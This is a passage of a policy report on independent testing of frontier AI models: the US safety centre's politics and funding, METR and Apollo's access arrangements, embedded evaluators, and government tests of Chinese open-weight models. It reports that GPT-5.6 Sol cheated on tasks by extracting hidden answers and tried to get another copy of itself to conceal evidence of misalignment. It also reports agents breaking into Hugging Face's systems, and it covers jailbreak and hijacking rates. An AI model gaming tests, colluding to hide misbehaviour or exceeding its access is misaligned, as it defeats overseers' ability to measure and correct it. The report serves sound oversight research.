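In June administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. As a civilian agency, the centre had been able to share its findings with the public and other researchers. In November 2024, for example, it and AISI released a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

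The centre continued to publish some work after the June halt. It released an assessment of a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, and NIST's November news list includes guidance, issued under the centre's new name, on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* was therefore too broad in reporting, in November 2026, that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

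The centre seems to have stopped publishing results for American labs' models. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, according to AP. The centre can still give its results to the lab that made the model and to other agencies, so the halt mainly affects people who relied on the published reports, such as academics and small firms choosing a model to build on.

### Closer to the president

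The centre's latest name follows from an order Trump issued in September. It requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. For now, the order defines the new term as the same technologies that the law already calls artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The name alone therefore does not change what the centre tests.

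A change in who runs the centre would matter more. On 12 October Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. That would have been around April, when the White House removed Burns.

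AP's report followed on 8 November. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which AP did not name. The two reports are broadly consistent, but both rely on unnamed sources and may describe different arrangements. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

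The line of command has since changed again. On 23 November a White House official said that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would serve as acting national cyber director, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Cairncross is leaving the post, and Trump's nominee, Kirsten Davies, still needs Senate confirmation. Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that coordinates federal AI policy. If he has taken over Cairncross's reported role in running the centre, the head of US intelligence now helps manage a civilian testing body. The cyber director's office also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain.

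Critics told AP that the White House might politicise decisions about dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. They also fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Explaining the move, a White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

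Good evidence supports the critics' worry about independence. The White House had removed a director, had an announcement taken down and stopped the publication of assessments before any new reporting line appeared in the press. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but with so few published reports, outsiders would have trouble detecting a change.

The argument about influence also has a basis, because the centre had little say when it was further from the White House. Fall's office appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable only days before the government restricted them in June. Transformer concludes that those tests had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A centre inside the White House might at least get its results to the people making the decisions.

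The centre could gain influence inside the government and at the same time lose the freedom to tell the public what it finds. A frontier lab might accept that, because it would still get its own results and could benefit from a tester whose findings are taken seriously.

### Ten, twenty or a hundred million dollars

Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer reports that the centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its total to about $15 million for the year.

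Long agent tests could use up this money quickly. The 400-task example from the first section costs $400,000 if each task uses 50 million output tokens, so 25 such runs would cost $10 million and leave nothing for salaries. The labs may well supply the tokens free when the centre tests their models, but the centre would then depend on them for compute as well as access.

Staff are the other large expense. Kratsios told a House committee in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said people who can test models can easily earn more in the private sector, and he wants the centre to attract them for temporary "tours of duty".

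Congress is considering a bill, H.R. 9363, that would establish the centre in law and make it harder for a future administration to abolish. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending laws. The bill would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the old abbreviation.

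The bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million a year, but withdrew it. He acknowledged that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. Transformer reports that a House rule also prevented the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Obernolte told Kratsios in July that the eventual need would be "closer to $100 million a year".

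Press reports disagree on how the US centre's budget compares with AISI's. AP says AISI gets about eight times as much, while Transformer says almost six times. Most of the difference comes from the loan, which AP leaves out. In June 2026, AISI reported regular funding of £66 million a year, or about $88 million at an assumed exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

| Annual funding for the US centre | Amount | AISI's £66 million as a multiple |
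|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | $10 million | 8.8 |
| Appropriation plus half of the loan | $15 million | 5.9 |
| Authorised by H.R. 9363, if passed | $20 million | 4.4 |
| Obernolte's estimate of the need | $100 million | 0.9 |

The US centre's appropriation alone is about one-ninth of AISI's funding, slightly less than AP's fraction. The comparison is rough because the two countries' financial years start at different times, and it leaves out the extra £120 million that Britain announced in October. The US centre's funding would exceed AISI's regular budget only if the centre received the sum that Obernolte wants.

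The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on 25 June 2026, which appears to be the bill's latest formal step. If both chambers do not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters would have to reintroduce it. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some committee members have discussed putting the centre in another department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety work.

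A newer bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the main testing role to the NSA instead. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers of covered models to give the NSA access before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model. The Commerce Department would write the regulations.

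### The promise to "model builders of all sizes"

In February 2025 the centre chose Scale AI, a private company, as its first outside evaluator. Scale mainly supplies training data for AI models but also has a research laboratory that designs tests. Until then, the centre had worked only with large AI companies. Scale AI announced that "model builders of all sizes" would be able to use new tests it was developing with the centre. A developer could have a model tested once and choose whether to share the result with government institutes around the world.

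The plan addressed a shortage, because a government centre with $10 million a year can't test every start-up's model. A private company can hire more staff if enough developers want tests. The government would help design the tests and Scale would run them. Scale suggested mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects. It promised interested companies more details "in the coming weeks", but the announcement didn't include a price.

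The partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, appeared 20 months later, on 28 October 2026. It has 600 questions about chemistry that someone could use for good or harm, such as molecular design and synthesis. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. A typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. By the formula in the first section, chance variation in a score on 600 questions is about 2 percentage points, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

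In the study, Scale also found that the models were no more likely to refuse questions that carried high risk and little benefit, although it had expected them to be. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Their ratings of how serious the questions were also differed significantly from those of experts. A small developer building a chemistry assistant on one of these models would want to know this. It would also want to test its own version, because further training can change how a model handles such requests.

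DualChem was built for the government rather than for small developers. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, described it as "giving the government another tool" for assessing risk. Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Scale has kept the questions private to keep them out of models' training data, so a start-up can't download DualChem and run it as it can the tests in Inspect Evals. It would need Scale or the government to run the test.

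A small firm would probably find it harder to get access to the questions than to pay for running them. If a model used 5,000 output tokens per question at $20 per million, all 600 answers would cost $60. Grading would cost extra, especially if a chemist had to check the answers, but a small firm could probably still afford it.

There is no public sign of the open service that Scale announced in 2025, and no small developer is publicly known to have used it. FedScoop mentions only frontier models among those tested and describes no way for other developers to apply. Scale would not give details of its other work with the centre. It may have tested small clients privately, since the original plan let developers keep their results private.

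Small developers may have more success elsewhere in NIST. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency introduced a separate platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. According to NIST's news list, what appears to be the same programme is run by its Technology Test and Evaluation Division and will give researchers a sequestered test environment. This could suit a university group or small firm that needs an outside score, if NIST admits them.

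The centre has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI during procurement. A small company that sells AI to the government might therefore have its product tested using the centre's methods, but the government would be testing it for its own purposes.

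## METR and other independent evaluators

Private evaluators with no official standing also test frontier models. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Both depend on labs for access, but they disagree about whether a lab should pay for the work.

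### Who pays

METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and foundations such as the Packard Foundation. AISI has also given it money, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess loss-of-control risks. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but these companies give it many free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering.

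METR now also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Barnes, wrote earlier in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR would accept such donations, except from senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. She gave those donations and the free model access as examples of conflicting incentives. She also wrote that fundraising limits how many people METR can recruit, because AI companies offer such high pay.

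According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks clients to pay fair market value because it wants evaluation to develop as larger, established industries have. It refuses work where the fee depends on the result, and it takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it.

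Apollo's approach can pay for staff without donations, but it makes the lab a customer that could hire another evaluator instead. METR avoids this problem by not taking cash from labs, but it still has a smaller version of the problem because it accepts tokens from them.

### Which models they test

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with the developer, and all 12 cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR says it aims to understand what frontier models can do and to try out arrangements for third-party testing, so it has little reason to evaluate a small firm's model.

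The other three reports cover open-weight models from China. METR reported on DeepSeek-V3 in February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 in March, and a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models in June. METR's *Featured Research* list marks all three "No company involvement". METR could test these models without the developers' permission, but it presumably had none of the internal records that a partner can supply. In October 2025, it reviewed the methodology for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, in partnership with the company. The list shows no independent test of an open-weight model since June 2025.

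A small developer appears to have no way to apply for a METR test, and it can't buy one because METR takes no payment for its evaluations. Apollo does take paid work, so a start-up with enough money could ask, although scheming is probably a remote worry for a firm that builds something like an invoicing tool. The start-up can still get free software and guidance from METR. METR's Hawk, an open-source platform for running agent tests at scale, builds on AISI's Inspect.

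### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026 METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought (its unedited written reasoning). OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex agent software, answers to a questionnaire about risk, scores from other benchmarks and information about incidents inside the company. METR used the model through an online connection and did not have its parameters. This roughly matches the model access at AL1, the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' three levels. METR did not disclose how long it had the model.

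METR tried to measure the model's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate, whereas AISI uses 80%. The measurement failed because the model cheated, which made the result depend on how METR counted the cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

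| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None reported |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That judgement may well be right, but METR based it partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on the benchmark scores from OpenAI, whose model it was testing.

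METR also could not check whether OpenAI's models were learning to hide bad behaviour. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, since this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. But if a later model misbehaved less often, METR could not tell whether it had improved or had become better at avoiding detection. METR wrote that answering this question would require deep access to internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing does not provide.

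A finding from Apollo, which also had early access, adds to this worry. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. It may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because METR saw substantial awareness of the test environment in the model's reasoning.

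METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. Both sides informally understood that the review would cover only confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or soften its tone. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

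These terms were still better than METR's first ones. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had no right to share its findings outside the labs during its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, and that it had not "audited" either model.

### Short windows and shared connections

Before a model's release, an evaluator may have access to it for more than 20 business days, for less than a week, or not at all. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Apollo and AISI each had for less than a week. In the summer of 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

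Evaluators can't always use all of that time. They often share one connection to the model with other testers, and the lab limits its traffic. Suppose the 400-task test from the first section uses 50 million tokens per task, or 20 billion in all, and the connection carries 2 million tokens a minute. One evaluator using it alone would need almost seven days. If four evaluators shared it equally, each would need almost 28 days, about all of a 20-business-day window. An evaluator with five days would have to cut the number of tasks or the tokens per task, and either cut makes the result less reliable.

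Rising compute costs add to the problem, and new tasks can be expensive to create. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark. It would use zero-days, serious software flaws that nobody has published, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. For a benchmark with 20 of them, the flaws alone would cost $1 million to $2 million. Canal would also be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier lab suggested that its model could instead search the open internet for new flaws, which would save money but raises questions about whose systems the model would be probing.

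### Staying on a lab's good side

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says the short windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks all arise because labs give access voluntarily. He told Axios that "as a result, you have to stay on their good side".

The argument holds even if the lab never threatens anyone. An evaluator that has spent years building tests for frontier models needs access to the next model to keep its work relevant. The lab can give that access to another evaluator, or to none, without explaining why. The evaluator's staff know this when they decide how hard to push for more time or how bluntly to word a finding. A small concession may even seem responsible to them, because losing access would end their chance to catch a more serious problem later.

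METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions help METR win a lab's trust, but they also mean that the public might never hear of it if a lab cut a test short or kept its results private.

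METR's record contains evidence against the argument. In May 2026, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research and development. Anthropic shared non-public material for the review, and METR published its view that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than it gave any other evaluator.

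So a lab can tolerate public criticism and keep working with the critic. But Anthropic had invited that review of its own published report, and a company that does this probably minds criticism less than most. It's also impossible to tell from this case whether evaluators have held back elsewhere. Companies had more control over METR's Frontier Risk Report, published the same month. METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, according to a METR post carried by backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

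### Why labs hold back

Labs have good reasons to be careful about access. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, ran three workshops on the subject with evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff from frontier labs. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven risks that came out of them:

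- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

Hurel and colleagues rate how severe each risk is for six kinds of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure. They match the risks to technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both. A lab could use the resulting matrix to refuse one risky kind of access without refusing the rest. The work covers only closed models, so it offers little to developers who publish their weights. Google supported the project.

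Evaluators who work for several labs might also unintentionally carry know-how from one company to its competitor, as Charnock and colleagues point out. A large evaluator could assign separate teams to rival labs, but METR and Apollo have few staff. Labs also have to find staff to supervise visitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a common standard would at least save time on negotiating terms.

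One such standard, AEF-1, written by Stosz and colleagues in 2025, already sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations. Its access condition requires evaluators to have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so the minimum depends on the claim being tested. An evaluator can test whether a model is able to write an attack program by querying a version without safeguards. To test whether the lab's monitors would catch a misbehaving model, the evaluator also needs the monitoring records. By this standard, METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol may have been enough to test capability, but it was not enough to establish whether models were learning to evade detection.

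The weak point of AEF-1 is the word "sufficient". Charnock and colleagues note that the standard does not specify when an evaluator needs a particular kind of access. A lab and an evaluator could both accept the standard and still disagree about whether a test required access to the model's internal workings.

### Proposals for proper audits

In January 2026, researchers including METR and Apollo staff proposed a more ambitious system, in which outside auditors would use deep access to non-public information to verify labs' safety and security claims (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). The auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

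The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence an audit can support. The first matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, which would give auditors more non-public information and make them less reliant on the company's own statements. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

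Several of their safeguards address the evaluators' dependence on labs. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people who moved between a lab and an auditor would face a cooling-off period. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees financial auditors in the US, could withdraw accreditation from audit firms that were too lenient, which would give them a reason to resist pressure from clients. The proposal would also create a lot of work for organisations such as METR and Apollo, so their staff stand to benefit from it.

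Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier labs pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, so that an evaluator could upset one lab without losing a client. However, the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, would start the fund. Evaluators would still rely on the industry as a whole, and the fund would not oblige any lab to give them access.

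### Evaluators inside the labs

Apollo Research has argued that outsiders need to be present while a lab develops a model. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A lab may also use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and the danger depends partly on the lab's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't examine by querying the model.

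Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and give them "employee-like access". On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes working with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

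Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, with only METR in the top tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without the company's approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

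OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo's terms appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the disclosure rules, which are noticeably tighter than METR's terms at Anthropic.

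| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six researchers, for four months |
| Access | Work laptops, office space and internal tools close to those of the company's own risk assessors | Code, data, training results and model versions needed for agreed claims, models and periods |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI authorises the employees; Apollo can suggest names |
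| What the company can remove from reports | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Explaining removals in public | Allowed | Allowed |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This right is valuable because readers can discount a conclusion for missing evidence only if they know the company withheld it.

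The other three arrangements at OpenAI are narrower still or serve a different purpose. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' inner workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but argues it falls short of Altman's promise.

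Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

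Those employees may be reluctant to talk. While OpenAI was finalising the contracts, it dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account, but the dismissals alone could well make remaining employees cautious with an assessor.

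One weakness of Anthropic's programme is the lab's business ties to Accenture, a consulting company it named as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the labs they assess.

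Anthropic and OpenAI have both linked their programmes to the White House accord. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory can still choose its auditor and negotiate what the auditor sees. The accord may have made embedded evaluation harder to abandon quietly, but both companies had already pledged to do it more than two weeks before the signing.

### Where the evaluators' time goes

The new programmes draw on a few small groups. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, excluding leadership. If the six researchers at Anthropic all come from that list, about a quarter of the listed staff are working with one company before METR has assigned anyone to OpenAI. Apollo has committed six people to OpenAI for four months.

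The demand could easily grow. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. If he is right, overseeing two or three companies well could occupy most of the experienced evaluators.

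Small developers already lacked help before the pledges. Nearly all of METR's partners before September 2026 were very large companies, and its last listed independent test of open-weight models was more than a year earlier. But the pledges make it less likely that METR or Apollo will have people free for anyone else. There is a reasonable case for putting frontier labs first, since an evaluator with six people to place may prevent more harm at Anthropic than at a start-up.

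More money and attention could eventually bring in new evaluators. Anthropic is already talking to Hugging Face and several other organisations, and Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme to help the field grow without lowering its standards. But training evaluators takes time, and the labs can hire them away. For now, a start-up that wants an outside evaluation has to find a less experienced evaluator or test its own model with the free tools.

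## Government tests of open-weight models after release

Government institutes test open-weight models without the developers' help, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, but they have more money and processors than METR. CAISI concentrates on Chinese models, and critics say that national rivalry shapes both which models it tests and how it presents the results.

### An order to test Chinese models

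President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish its evaluations. NIST announced the first results on 30 September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. According to the announcement, the centre's other tasks include assessing the use of foreign AI, the state of international competition and "malign foreign influence".

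That evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the downloaded weights locally instead of using DeepSeek's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on US frontier models to obey malicious instructions that pulled them away from the user's task. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

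In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model to date, though only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its report on 1 May. The report does not identify anyone who requested the test, so CAISI presumably ran it under the standing order in the Action Plan. CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

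| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
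| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

Two of the benchmarks are not public. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The other is a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

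CAISI ran the model on cloud-based H200 and B200 processors with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. It reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check for mistakes in the set-up. The agent tests used AISI's Inspect, with a cap of 1 million tokens per task for hacking and PortBench and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI's count gives input tokens less weight than output tokens, so a model can use more tokens in total than the cap. The caps are still low by the standard of AISI's July warning, so the results may understate what all four models can do.

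The overall score comes from item response theory, a method for marking exams in which some questions are harder than others. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

On CAISI's scale, every 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini may be due to chance, since the two 95% confidence intervals overlap.

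CAISI measured how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by finding the American model with a similar score, GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own technical report implies a lag of only about two months, because it puts the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek picked, and worse on several that its report left out.

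CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. But the eight-month figure also depends on how CAISI weighted the benchmarks. Each field counts equally, so the one puzzle benchmark, where DeepSeek did poorly, counts as much as the three mathematics contests together. The contests are also too easy to separate strong models. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, so the 3-point gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 is about one problem.

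CAISI changed its mix of tests in its July report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which gave no abstract-reasoning scores and added a second hacking benchmark. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The new mix could account for some of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six.

CAISI compared DeepSeek's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was similar in both ability and price per token. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. These figures cover only the tasks that both models solved and use the developers' advertised prices.

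CAISI says that it estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only part of the benchmark, that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', and that a technical fault left GPT-5.4 mini without an ARC-AGI-2 result. The report covers only ability and cost, so a company can't use it to learn whether V4 Pro is as easy to hijack as DeepSeek's earlier models were.

### AISI's comparison on hacking

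AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, examines how long defenders have to prepare. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months, companies have about six months to fix their systems before attackers can get models with similar hacking abilities and no safeguards.

AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out. Each model had five attempts at 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A technically minded beginner could usually solve the 18 easiest tasks, while the eight hardest require ten or more years of experience. AISI also gave each model ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

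On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. Both open models still matched the same closed models when AISI repeated the test with 50 million tokens per task and its full set of 96 tasks, so the token cap doesn't explain the result. In The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

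From these results, AISI made its headline estimate that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. In The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. This puts DeepSeek V4 Pro more than seven months behind the frontier on that test.

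AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. When a model gets stuck partway through an attack, the record doesn't show whether it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The networks also have no active defenders. AISI did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models, so the models are probably slightly more capable than the results suggest.

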